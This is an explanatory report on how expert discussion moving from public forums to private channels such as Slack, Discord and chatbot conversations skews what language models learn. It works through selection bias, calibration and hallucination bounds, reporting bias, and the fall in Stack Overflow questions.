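# How moving expert discussion into private channels skews what language models learn

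## How expert discussion reaches a training corpus, and how it stops

A large language model learns to write by predicting what comes next across trillions of words of existing text. Most of that text comes from a public corpus, which developers collect from openly accessible web pages. Experts have written on such pages for decades, often to answer one another's questions on mailing lists and forums. Much of that discussion now happens in private channels, such as workplace chat, closed groups, email and conversations with chatbots. Web crawlers, the software that copies pages for search engines and archives, cannot read these channels. If the discussion that went private differs from the discussion that stayed public, a model trained on the public part learns a skewed picture of the field, and adding more public text will not correct it.

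### An answer on a public forum

Suppose someone asks on a public forum why a web service loses its database connections every night. An engineer replies that network equipment between the service and the database drops any connection that sits idle too long, so the service should renew its connections before that limit. The engineer also warns that the obvious fix, allowing more connections, made the outages worse when their own team tried it.

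The forum publishes the thread at an address that anyone can open, so a crawler can copy it. Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web that many training corpora start from, fetches several billion new pages a month. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a count for each later stage.

| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left |
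| --- | --- |
| Common Crawl copies up to December 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

Software extracts the page's text and applies crude filters, which discard it if it comes from a blocked site, is too short or too long, repeats itself, contains too many symbols or is not in English. A thread made up mostly of pasted error logs could fail the symbol test, but the engineer's few paragraphs of prose should pass.

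The team then removes duplicates. If another site has copied the thread word for word, the team keeps one version. If only the header and footer differ, a second pass detects the overlap by comparing short fingerprints of the documents and keeps the most recently crawled page.

The team then sorts the remaining text by topic and scores it for quality. The scoring program was trained on good examples, mainly chatbot dialogues and a set of questions with long plain-language answers, and on bad examples sampled from ordinary web text. An explanation written for a stranger resembles the good examples, but a clipped exchange between colleagues probably resembles them less, so chat might score badly even when it reaches the open web.

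Roughly one in eighty documents from the first count remained in the last, though the first count includes many repeat visits to the same pages. About a third of the deduplicated pool went into the mix.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. For Olmo 3, it took over 90% of the computing. Web pages supplied 76% of the text, academic PDFs about 14% and program code about 7%, so a model also learns from expertise that never passed through a discussion. Fine-tuning, a later stage, trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Between the two, the Olmo 3 team ran an intermediate stage on about a sixtieth as much text as pretraining, and reserved small but valuable sources for it because they would have little effect in pretraining. The archive of a specialist mailing list is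 roughly that kind of source.

Other open pipelines look similar. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own method with four well-known web corpora, and all of them remove duplicates. Commercial developers publish much less about their data.

### The same answer in a company chat

If a colleague asks the same question on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the engineer types the same reply there, only people with an account in the company's workspace can open the message. A crawler that requests it gets a login page.

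Nayak (2025) asked on Common Crawl's mailing list how the archive handles subscription sites (*Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*). Greg Lindahl replied for Common Crawl that its crawler always follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages not to visit. The crawler also doesn't try to log in and never sends cookies, the small files a site uses to recognize returning visitors. Messages behind a login are therefore excluded before any filter could assess their quality.

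Private documents sometimes reach the open web, but developers filter some of them out before training. When the Olmo 3 team cleaned personal information from its PDFs, it considered whether each type of document was meant for the public. It kept conference papers that listed their authors' names and employers but removed bank statements with the same details.

The message could still reach a model if someone handed it over. Slack's *Privacy Principles* rule out training generative models on customers' messages unless the customer opts in. In 2025 Slack's owner, Salesforce, also changed the terms for Slack's programming interfaces to prohibit outside software from exporting messages in bulk, keeping lasting copies or using the data in language models, according to the National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). Customers who build software for their own internal use keep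 unrestricted access to their messages, according to Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025). The employer therefore largely decides whether the messages reach a model. If the employer sells or licenses the archive to an AI developer, the messages become licensed private data, meaning non-public records that a developer obtains by purchase, licence or terms of service.

### Who can read which channel

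Forums and mailing lists with web archives are among the most open channels for expert discussion, and chat can be too. *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (2021) counted 2,171 communities on Gitter, a chat service for programmers, with open access to the rooms and free access to their history.

Discord hosts chat "servers", many of which anyone may join, and experts talk there. An interviewee in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) described the server of EleutherAI, an open AI research group, as a "mostly public environment" where developers from closed companies discuss the technology with outsiders. Ordinary web crawls do not collect these conversations, but other software can. For *Discord Unveiled* (2025), Aquino, Bento and colleagues used Discord's programming interface to collect 2.05 billion messages from 3,167 public servers, about a tenth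 of those in Discord's directory. The main barrier to training on such messages is Discord's *Developer Policy* (2024), which forbids scraping and forbids training models on message content without Discord's permission.

Closed groups admit only people who are invited, and workplace systems admit only employees, so researchers are kept out as well as crawlers. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Machine Learning Asset Management* (2024) draws on nearly 5,000 posts from the forums of machine-learning tools, but it excludes the tools' Discord and Slack channels because their owners' policies prevented collection. Such restrictions are part of the reason there is little evidence about private channels.

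Conversations with chatbots are an unusual case because the company that runs the chatbot has the full text. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default, while business customers' chats are typically excluded. A question that someone would once have asked on a forum may therefore still reach that provider's next model, but not other developers' models. The chat contains the model's reply but no engineer's answer, unless the user is an engineer who supplies one.

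Practitioners have changed channels several times. Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, opened in 1980, and mailing lists served the same purpose by email. Web forums added browsing and search. Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow followed, where readers vote on answers. *Assessing the Performance of Question-and-Answer Communities Using Survival Analysis* (2014) cites a finding that experts in the statistics language R were leaving their mailing list for such a site, apparently drawn by its points and rewards. Both places are public, so a crawler can still collect the discussion after such a move. A move to chat can take discussion out of public view, but doesn't always. Käfer, Graziotin and colleagues (2018), in *Communication in Open-Source Projects*, searched the descriptions of 400 software projects for the channels they advertised. Modern chat systems made up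 18.2% of the channels and mailing lists 10%. Gitter, a service with open rooms, accounted for 13.4 of those 18.2 points, so most of the advertised chat channels at that time were on an open service. A shift to chat is therefore weak evidence of a shift to private channels unless the chat service is known.

### What kinds of knowledge are at stake

The engineer's reply contains two kinds of knowledge. Recognizing that an idle-connection limit is behind a nightly outage takes expertise, the ability to judge a case correctly from experience in the field. The warning about the obvious fix is failure knowledge, which is what practitioners know about things that did not work, broke or nearly went wrong. Official documentation might well contain the diagnosis, but it is less likely to describe what went wrong for one team.

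Practitioner norms are the shared, often unwritten standards by which people in a field judge what is proper, safe or good work. Collins and Thorne (2026) give an example from physics in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The sociologist Harry Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One of them acknowledged that it was professionally done, with clear text and good figures, but they declined to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations formed a closed circle, and the style matched a familiar type of anti-relativity paper. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn what to ignore by talking in small groups of experts, and that language models are not included in those groups.

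This argument is based on how physicists learn and doesn't measure what models lack. A norm that nobody states in public can still show in what people publish and cite. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might stumble on similar criteria from written sources, since fringe journals leave a different statistical trace from respectable ones.

### Four reasons for a gap

Knowledge can be missing from a public corpus because

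- nobody ever wrote it down;
- people wrote it in a private channel;
- law or contract keeps the text closed, as with a subscription journal or Discord's ban on training;
- the site that holds it blocks crawlers, which King and colleagues note that more sites now do.

This report is about expert writing in private channels. A model may also lack a piece of expertise because a site blocks the crawler, a publisher requires a licence, or nobody wrote the expertise down. The gap by itself does not favor any of these explanations, but they differ in what would close it. A blocked site can admit the crawler again, and a publisher can sell a licence. An archive of company chat might supply what colleagues wrote to one another, but not expertise that was never written down. The categories also overlap, since a Slack message is both behind a login and under contract.

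The unwritten kind, tacit knowledge, is know-how that people use but seldom or never put into words. It is the easiest kind to confuse with private writing. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Collins began studying tacit knowledge around 1970, when he wrote a master's thesis about a research group trying to replicate a new type of laser (Physics Today's *Q&A*, 2021).

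TEA lasers needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Because it was heavy, scientists working from the circuit diagram put it on the bench, and the laser did not work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, giving it the low inductance that a fast high-voltage pulse requires. A newcomer who copied the arrangement could succeed without knowing why. People only later described the difference in terms of inductance and wrote it down.

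So some tacit knowledge passes through talk and demonstration before it reaches print, and a private chat may be where someone first puts it into words. Collins and Thorne blur the boundary further by counting email and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of speech. Their case for a gap is strong for knowledge that passes by word of mouth in a laboratory, but they say less about how much practitioners have typed into channels that a developer could collect with permission.

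### Private text at the time of use

A model can also read a document it never trained on. In retrieval, software searches a collection for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) sorts knowledge by how a model can get it. The model can produce some knowledge from its weights, the numbers set by training, and can find some in documents it can search. Other knowledge is known only to experts, whom someone must ask, or requires an experiment that hasn't been done. A model can search the engineer's Slack message like any other document, but only if it has access to the workspace.

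Slack sells this kind of access. Its *Using the Real-time Search API* describes how approved software can fetch relevant messages and supply them to a language model without storing them elsewhere. A model used at the engineer's company could therefore draw on messages that were missing from its training data.

A start-up with no archive to search, however, gains nothing from the engineer's message. Retrieval also requires a person or the model to start a search. A model with access to the archive will probably find the warning when asked about lost connections, but it may not search for old outages when asked to design a new service. Testing a model on its own and testing it with a company's files can therefore give different results that are both correct.

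### What the argument has to establish

The case that private channels skew language models, and that something can be done about it, has four links.

1. Discussion moved. New questions on Stack Overflow fell by about three quarters in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, by the figures in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), but *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no such fall on Reddit. A drop on one site also leaves open where the talk went, or whether it simply stopped.
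2. What moved differs from what stayed. If a random tenth of all expert discussion went private, public corpora would be smaller and otherwise much the same. There are reasons to expect a difference. *Rationale in Development Chat Messages* (2017), a study of how programmers record the reasons for their decisions, quotes earlier research to the effect that developers reveal their thinking most naturally to other developers. An engineer may also prefer to confess a failed fix to colleagues. Showing it takes a comparison of private records with public ones.
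3. Models are worse for it. A model might learn the same thing from manuals, code or textbooks, or work it out. The loss has to appear in what models get wrong, or in how sure they are when they are wrong.
4. Private data can repair the damage, or it cannot. Companies choose which records to sell, and de-identification, the removal of names and other details so that people in the records cannot readily be recognized, may take useful context with it. A purchased archive could bring in a skew of its own even if everything above holds.

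## Why missing text can bias a model: the theory

Losing text at random shrinks a corpus but leaves its proportions about right. If text disappears because of its content, the proportions change, and the resulting error is selection bias.

### One technique, two public records

Suppose practitioners try a repair technique 10,000 times and it fails 40% of the time. At first they post one attempt in ten on public forums, whatever the outcome. Then they start discussing failures in private chat, so they still post one success in ten but only one failure in fifty.

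| | All attempts | Public posts before the move | Public posts after the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes | 6,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Failures | 4,000 | 400 | 80 |
| Failure rate | 40% | 40% | 11.8% |

Before the move, the failure rate in public posts matches the rate in practice. If practitioners had posted only one attempt in a hundred, the estimate would have been noisier, but no more likely to be too low than too high. After the move, the public record contains 680 posts, or 6.8% of attempts. All of these posts are true, but their failure rate is 11.8%.

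In practice there are 4 failures for every 6 successes. Practitioners post failures at a fifth of the rate of successes, so the public odds of failure are a fifth as high, or 4 to 30, which is a failure rate of 11.8%. The two posting rates affect this figure only through their ratio. If practitioners posted every success and a fifth of their failures, 68% of all attempts would be public and the public failure rate would still be 11.8%.

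The trend is misleading too. Someone following the forums would see the failure rate drop from 40% to 11.8% and might conclude that the technique had improved, when practitioners had only changed where they talk.

Some gaps are easier to repair. If database engineers post less than web developers, but each post shows which field its writer works in, an analyst can give the database posts more weight. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a technical term that goes back to Donald Rubin. They call data "missing completely at random" when the gap is unrelated to anything of interest. Neither term fits the missing failures, because the outcome affects whether anyone posts about it. An analyst can't tell from the remaining posts how much extra weight to give a failure.

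### How large the error is

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how far an average over recorded cases can be from the average over all cases. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error as a product of three factors:

$$\text{recorded average} - \text{true average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the share of cases recorded, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity over all cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being recorded and the quantity's value. This correlation is zero on average when recording is unrelated to the value.

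The recorded average differs from the true one by the covariance between a value and whether it was recorded, divided by $f$. Covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no recording indicator is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing that by $f$ gives the square root in the formula. This derivation requires no assumption about how people choose what to record.

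We can apply it to the technique by giving each failed attempt the value 1 and each success the value 0, so that the average is the failure rate.

- The recorded share $f$ is 0.068, so the square root is 3.702.
- The standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6}$, or 0.4899.
- Public failures make up 0.8% of all attempts. If posting had nothing to do with the outcome, they would make up 0.068 × 0.4, or 2.72%. The covariance is the difference, −0.0192. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, 0.2517 and 0.4899, gives a correlation of about −0.156.

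The product is −0.282. A true rate of 40% minus 28.2 percentage points is the 11.8% in the table.

Now suppose there is ten times as much text at the same posting rates. Practitioners make 100,000 attempts and post 6,800 of them, including 800 failures. All three factors are unchanged, so the error is too, but the estimate looks more precise. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A conventional 95% confidence interval around the public failure rate narrows from 9.3–14.2% to 11.0–12.5%, and neither range comes near the true rate of 40%.

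Meng also converts such an error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would give an equally inaccurate estimate. For the technique it is about three, so asking three practitioners at random would give, on average, about as accurate an estimate as reading all 680 posts, or all 6,800.

A correlation of −0.156 is large compared with the one in Meng's own example, the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey was about −0.005. Meng calculates that even a correlation that small would have made self-reports from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

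Later studies have found the same pattern. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that in a large survey of the 2024 election, estimates of Trump's vote tended to fall further outside their confidence intervals in states with larger samples. The errors exceeded ten standard deviations in states such as California and Texas but stayed within the expected range in states with small samples, such as Wyoming. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys in India with official vaccination figures. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was less accurate than the one with 2,700.

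These surveys estimate a single number whose true value later became known. Meng stresses that the correlation between a case's value and whether it was recorded can't be estimated from the recorded cases alone, since all of them are recorded. For expert discussion, the equivalent of an election result might be a company's complete log of attempts, compared with what its staff posted in public.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an article that applied the framework to large surveys, objects that the correlation leaves out every error except sampling bias and doesn't show whether a dataset is good enough to track trends. Both objections apply to forums. Meng's identity assumes that recorded values are correct, but an engineer can post that a fix worked when it didn't. A skewed record can also show the correct direction of change. If the technique got worse and failed half the time,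 with posting rates unchanged, the failure rate in public posts would rise from 11.8% to 16.7%.

### Calibrated on public text, overconfident in practice

Pretraining pushes a language model to match the frequencies in its text, though the model does more than compute averages. This matters for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

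Suppose a model reads posts that begin "I tried the technique and it" and has to predict whether the next words report success or failure. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. The average loss for two possible forecasts is as follows.

| Forecast chance of failure | Average loss on public posts after the move | Average loss over all attempts |
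| --- | --- | --- |
| 11.8% | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

A model that somehow started with the correct figure would do worse on the public posts, and further training would move it toward 11.8%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If raising or lowering the probability of a whole group of responses would reduce the loss, the model has not reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make such adjustments should therefore end pretraining with a small calibration error. They cite GPT-4, which OpenAI found to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

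Models can also learn a rate that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned chat models on single flips of invented coins, and the models could then say whether a coin was biased. Presumably they would also have called a fair coin biased if the training data had left out most of its tails.

A model that matches the public record perfectly after the move will therefore give the technique an 88% chance of success, when the real chance is 60%. A developer who tests it on public posts held back from training will find it well calibrated, because the same posting habits shaped those posts. To detect its overconfidence, the developer needs a set of attempts collected regardless of how they turned out.

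Training the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure may not help either. Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state a confidence threshold and penalize mistakes accordingly. At a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose the question is whether the technique will work. The model estimates that "yes" will score 0.53 points on average, so it answers "yes". The true average is −0.6 points, so the model should have abstained, but it applied the rule correctly to a wrong probability.

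Missing text can also make a model too pessimistic. People often visit a help forum because something broke, so failures may be overrepresented there. If 40% of attempts failed, and practitioners posted 10% of failures and 2% of successes, the public failure rate would be 77%. A real corpus mixes help forums with vendors' blogs and conference talks, and a model's estimate may depend on which of them a question resembles. The claim that private channels make models overconfident therefore needs evidence that reports of failures moved there more than reports of successes did. The well-known tendency of journals to favor positive results makes this plausible, but it is weak evidence about chat.

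### Facts that appear only once

A model can estimate a failure rate from many posts. But practitioners also share facts that follow no pattern, such as the date of an outage or the idle limit one vendor chose, and a model that hasn't read such a fact can only guess it.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated model will state falsehoods about facts of this sort, which they call "arbitrary". Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules. The bound is close to the number of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, each of which is assumed to contain at most one such fact. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and answers, counting the questions that appear exactly once with an answer and dividing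 by the number of training examples.

The once-seen share is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training examples. Suppose 100 million examples each state one person's birthday. Ten million people appear eight times each, which accounts for 80 million examples, and another 20 million people appear once. The once-seen share is then 20 million out of 100 million, or 20%. Dividing by the 30 million people instead is an easy mistake and would give 67%.

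The bound rests on an older idea from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, then about 20% of further examples from the same source would concern people not yet seen. A calibrated model has to assign about 20% probability to new statements, to match how often they occur. But each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and the training data doesn't show which is right, so nearly everything the model generates in that 20% will be false.

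Kalai and colleagues state the result with its corrections. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the once-seen share, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the model's calibration error. In the birthday case the second and third terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples the third term alone would be 0.90 and the guarantee would be empty. The bound is nearly tight for large samples. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% here.

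Several assumptions limit what follows for real models.

- The facts have no pattern. Each correct answer is a random pick from the possible ones, independent of the rest. An idle limit may come close to this, but a diagnosis that follows from how networks behave does not.
- The training text contains no errors, and each fact has one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail.
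- Users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, and again expect more errors without it.
- The model cannot simply abstain. The 2023 version has no "I don't know" at all. The 2025 version allows it, but a calibrated model says it only as often as the training text does.
- The model stays calibrated. One that answers only from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" need never state a falsehood, and later training can move a model in that direction.

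According to *Innovation* (2026), the correction to the 2023 bound grows with the number of training documents unless we make a further assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts. Without that assumption, the bound rules nothing out once the corpus is large enough.

Simulations support the general relationship. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) varied the once-seen share and the calibration error, and found that deliberately miscalibrating models by concentrating their probability on facts they had learned well reduced hallucination. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), novelty in the training set also drove hallucination in these simulations, as the bound predicts. Outside simulations, Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on often-repeated facts such as Einstein's birthday.

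To see how a move to private channels would affect the bound, suppose seven of every eight birthday examples vanish at random. About 12.5 million remain, and roughly 6.4 million of them concern a person who now appears only once. The once-seen share rises from 20% to about 51%. Random loss would not have biased the technique's failure rate, but it still leaves the model with fewer facts.

Suppose instead that only the 20 million one-time birthdays move to private channels. No remaining birthday appears only once, so the once-seen share falls to zero and the lower bound becomes trivial. But a user who asks about one of those 20 million people will get a guess or no answer. The once-seen share measures how incomplete a model's knowledge is relative to its own training text. A low share doesn't show that the model knows what practitioners ask about, because their questions may concern facts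 that have left the public web.

### What writers leave out because readers know it

Text can also mislead when nobody hides or moves anything, because writers skip what their readers already know. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text and extracted simple claims from a separate collection of books, news and blogs.

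Nearly a million of the extracted claims were about people having eyes, but fewer than 1,600 were about people having a spleen. The word "murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed". The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. "Won the race" appeared over six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

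The race counts resemble the technique example, in which practitioners post successes at five times the rate of failures. They aren't an estimate of that ratio, because many pages can mention the same victory and because the counts are about racing rather than engineering.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. Writers try to be informative, so they leave out what readers know or can work out, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. Writers also prefer topics that interest people. Both habits depend on the audience. An engineer writing to a colleague can leave out what they both take for granted, while a stranger on a forum may need it spelled out.

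This suggests that public question-and-answer sites are worth more than their size implies, because experts write down things there that they would never tell each other. It also suggests that a purchased chat archive would not fully replace them, because it might contain the failed fixes but omit the background that both engineers knew.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, which looked at how often image captions mention position, number, time or what is absent. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned web images, described spatial relations in a way that a model could learn from. They then asked people to caption the same 100 images under different instructions. With the general instructions of an existing dataset, 2% of captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned time.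 When the instructions asked for this information, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Asking for longer captions produced more of what people already tended to mention, but not what they usually left out.

Kamath and colleagues also found that more data and larger models barely improved most of these skills in one family of image-text models. Fine-tuning was more promising. They trained an existing model on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7%. The larger commercial models they tested did much better without this fine-tuning. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial questions, though only 64.7% on those about absence. The commercial models' training data is secret, so it isn't clear whether scale or better data explains their higher scores.

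Results from text-only models give more reason to think that scale helps overcome reporting bias. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, and early models also ranked green first. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that early models judged common but unstated events better than raw counts would, though they overestimated the likelihood of very rare ones. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colors of 521 objects. For objects with a single typical color, phrase counts from books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 80.8% right after seeing five examples. On the full test, larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to human judgments and slightly further from the counts.

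So a large model does not simply reproduce how often two words occur together. But the counts covered only phrases of two or three words, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer passages may state the colors. Their result is therefore strong evidence against a crude version of the theory, in which models copy local word frequencies, but weaker evidence that models can recover facts from text that never contained them.

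### What a model can recover

Writers often imply facts they don't state. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that glasses often break. Similarly, an engineer who posts that a fix "finally worked" implies that earlier attempts failed. A model trained on thousands of such posts about a technique could learn that it is harder than its publicly reported success rate suggests.

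*Connecting the Dots* shows that language models can sometimes infer facts that no training document states. Researchers gave invented names to five real cities and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. No document said that one of the five was Paris, but the fine-tuned model could name that city's country and a typical food. Such inference was unreliable, especially with smaller models or when the structure to be inferred was complex.

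The distances identified the place because only one place fit them all, but the posts about the technique fit more than one failure rate. If the technique fails 40% of the time and failures are posted a fifth as often as successes, about 11.8% of the posts will report failure. The share is the same if the technique fails 11.8% of the time and both outcomes are posted equally often. No model, however capable, can tell these two cases apart from reported outcomes alone. It would need other evidence, such as a remark that nobody posts their failures or a support contract priced for frequent repairs.

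*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) tries to fill such gaps by training a model to write out the background knowledge and reasoning that probably lay behind a text, then training it on the text and the reconstruction together. This should help when the missing steps can be inferred from the text. But to reconstruct an unreported failure, the model has to rely on what it already learned from the same public record.

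Models may also learn which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people. One random tag marked reliable statements, which agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and another marked unreliable ones, which didn't. In a second round, the model absorbed new statements with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one. The effect was small but significant, and it was larger in bigger models. On a more direct test, the model learned statements with a brand-new tag better than those with the reliable one, which remains unexplained.

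Weighing sources by reliability does little to correct a model's picture of the technique, because all 680 posts are accurate and the error comes from the posts that are missing. It would help if some of the public posts were false. A model could still learn that incident reports, for example, cover failures more fully than product blogs do, but it would then have to apply that lesson to a technique whose failures neither source describes.

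Other public material can make up for lost discussion. If a manual gives the idle limit, a model can learn it without the forum thread. Code can show a workaround, and a comment beside it sometimes explains what broke. But these sources are selective too. Programmers usually keep the version that worked, and the change history may not record why they dropped the others.

Trial and error is the most direct correction, because it replaces selectively reported cases with new ones. If a model with suitable tools tries the technique 20 times and sees eight failures, that result is about 175 times more likely if the true failure rate is 40% than if it is 11.8%. Twenty new attempts therefore outweigh thousands of selectively posted ones, if the model treats them as better evidence than what it has read.

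Twenty attempts at a software problem with automatic tests may take minutes, while a single attempt at a drug, a bridge or a change to a live power network may take months or put people at risk. The theory therefore predicts the most lasting harm where public text underreports failures, other public sources don't describe them, and trying again is slow or dangerous.

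## Platform records: what left public forums and where it went

Programmers asked 207,169 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. Anyone can query or download the site's posts, so most research on the decline of expert forums is about Stack Overflow, and researchers know much less about other places.

| Month | New questions | Change since November 2022 |
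| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2014 | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 | 109,120 | |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −84% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −96% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −99% |

Cornelißen took these counts from the site's public database for *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so the second row shows the last month before it could have had much effect.

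The database leaves out deleted questions, so counts for recent months keep shrinking. The total for July 2026 was 1,304 in mid-August, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), and 1,175 by late October. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* used an older count of 25,566 for December 2024 and found a fall of about three quarters in two years; the newer count gives 84%. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the real decline is probably a little steeper than the table suggests.

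Monthly questions had already fallen by 47% before ChatGPT was released. Many programmers blame the site's harsh tone toward beginners and its moderators' habit of quickly closing questions as duplicates. Huxiu reports that after moderation became stricter in 2014, nearly half of new users' questions were closed or marked down. People may also have asked fewer questions because they could search the millions of answers already on the site.

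The site's old answers are still public. A January 2026 copy holds about 60 million questions and answers that developers can train models on. The fall in posting therefore matters most for software that appeared or changed after 2022, which has far fewer public threads.

### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

Posting on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) instead uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change on Stack Overflow with the change on similar forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. The method assumes that, without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would have followed the other forums. For example, if weekly posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow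 and by 10% on the other forums, Stack Overflow would have kept 70% of its posts instead of the expected 90%, which is about 22% fewer posts than it would have had without ChatGPT.

They chose four comparison forums. Two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in both countries. The others were two mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time. The published version of the study, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), fits this model to weekly posts:

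$$\log(\text{posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \times \text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the usual size of platform $p$, and $\lambda_t$ accounts for anything that affected all the platforms in week $t$, such as a holiday. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the effect of interest, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error.

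The 2023 preprint estimated $\beta$ at −0.170, a fall of about 16% ($1 - e^{-0.170}$). The published estimate is −0.163, or 15%. Both are averages over roughly six months, during which the gap widened to about 25%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China could reach ChatGPT anyway. For questions alone, the estimated fall was 10%, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

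The method needs comparison forums that ChatGPT and its rivals have barely affected. Soon there were none left, because good models became available in Russia and China and models got much better at mathematics. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore ended their estimates in May 2023. Most of the fall in the table came after that, and nobody has a causal estimate of this quality for the later fall.

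Chatbots are still the most likely main cause. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers in its annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But a forum's decline can also lead to further decline, because with fewer readers, an expert gains less recognition for a good answer and has less reason to write one.

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compares activity in Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics in the months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. The number of questions fell markedly, and the paper estimates that daily visits fell by about 12%, or a million people a day.

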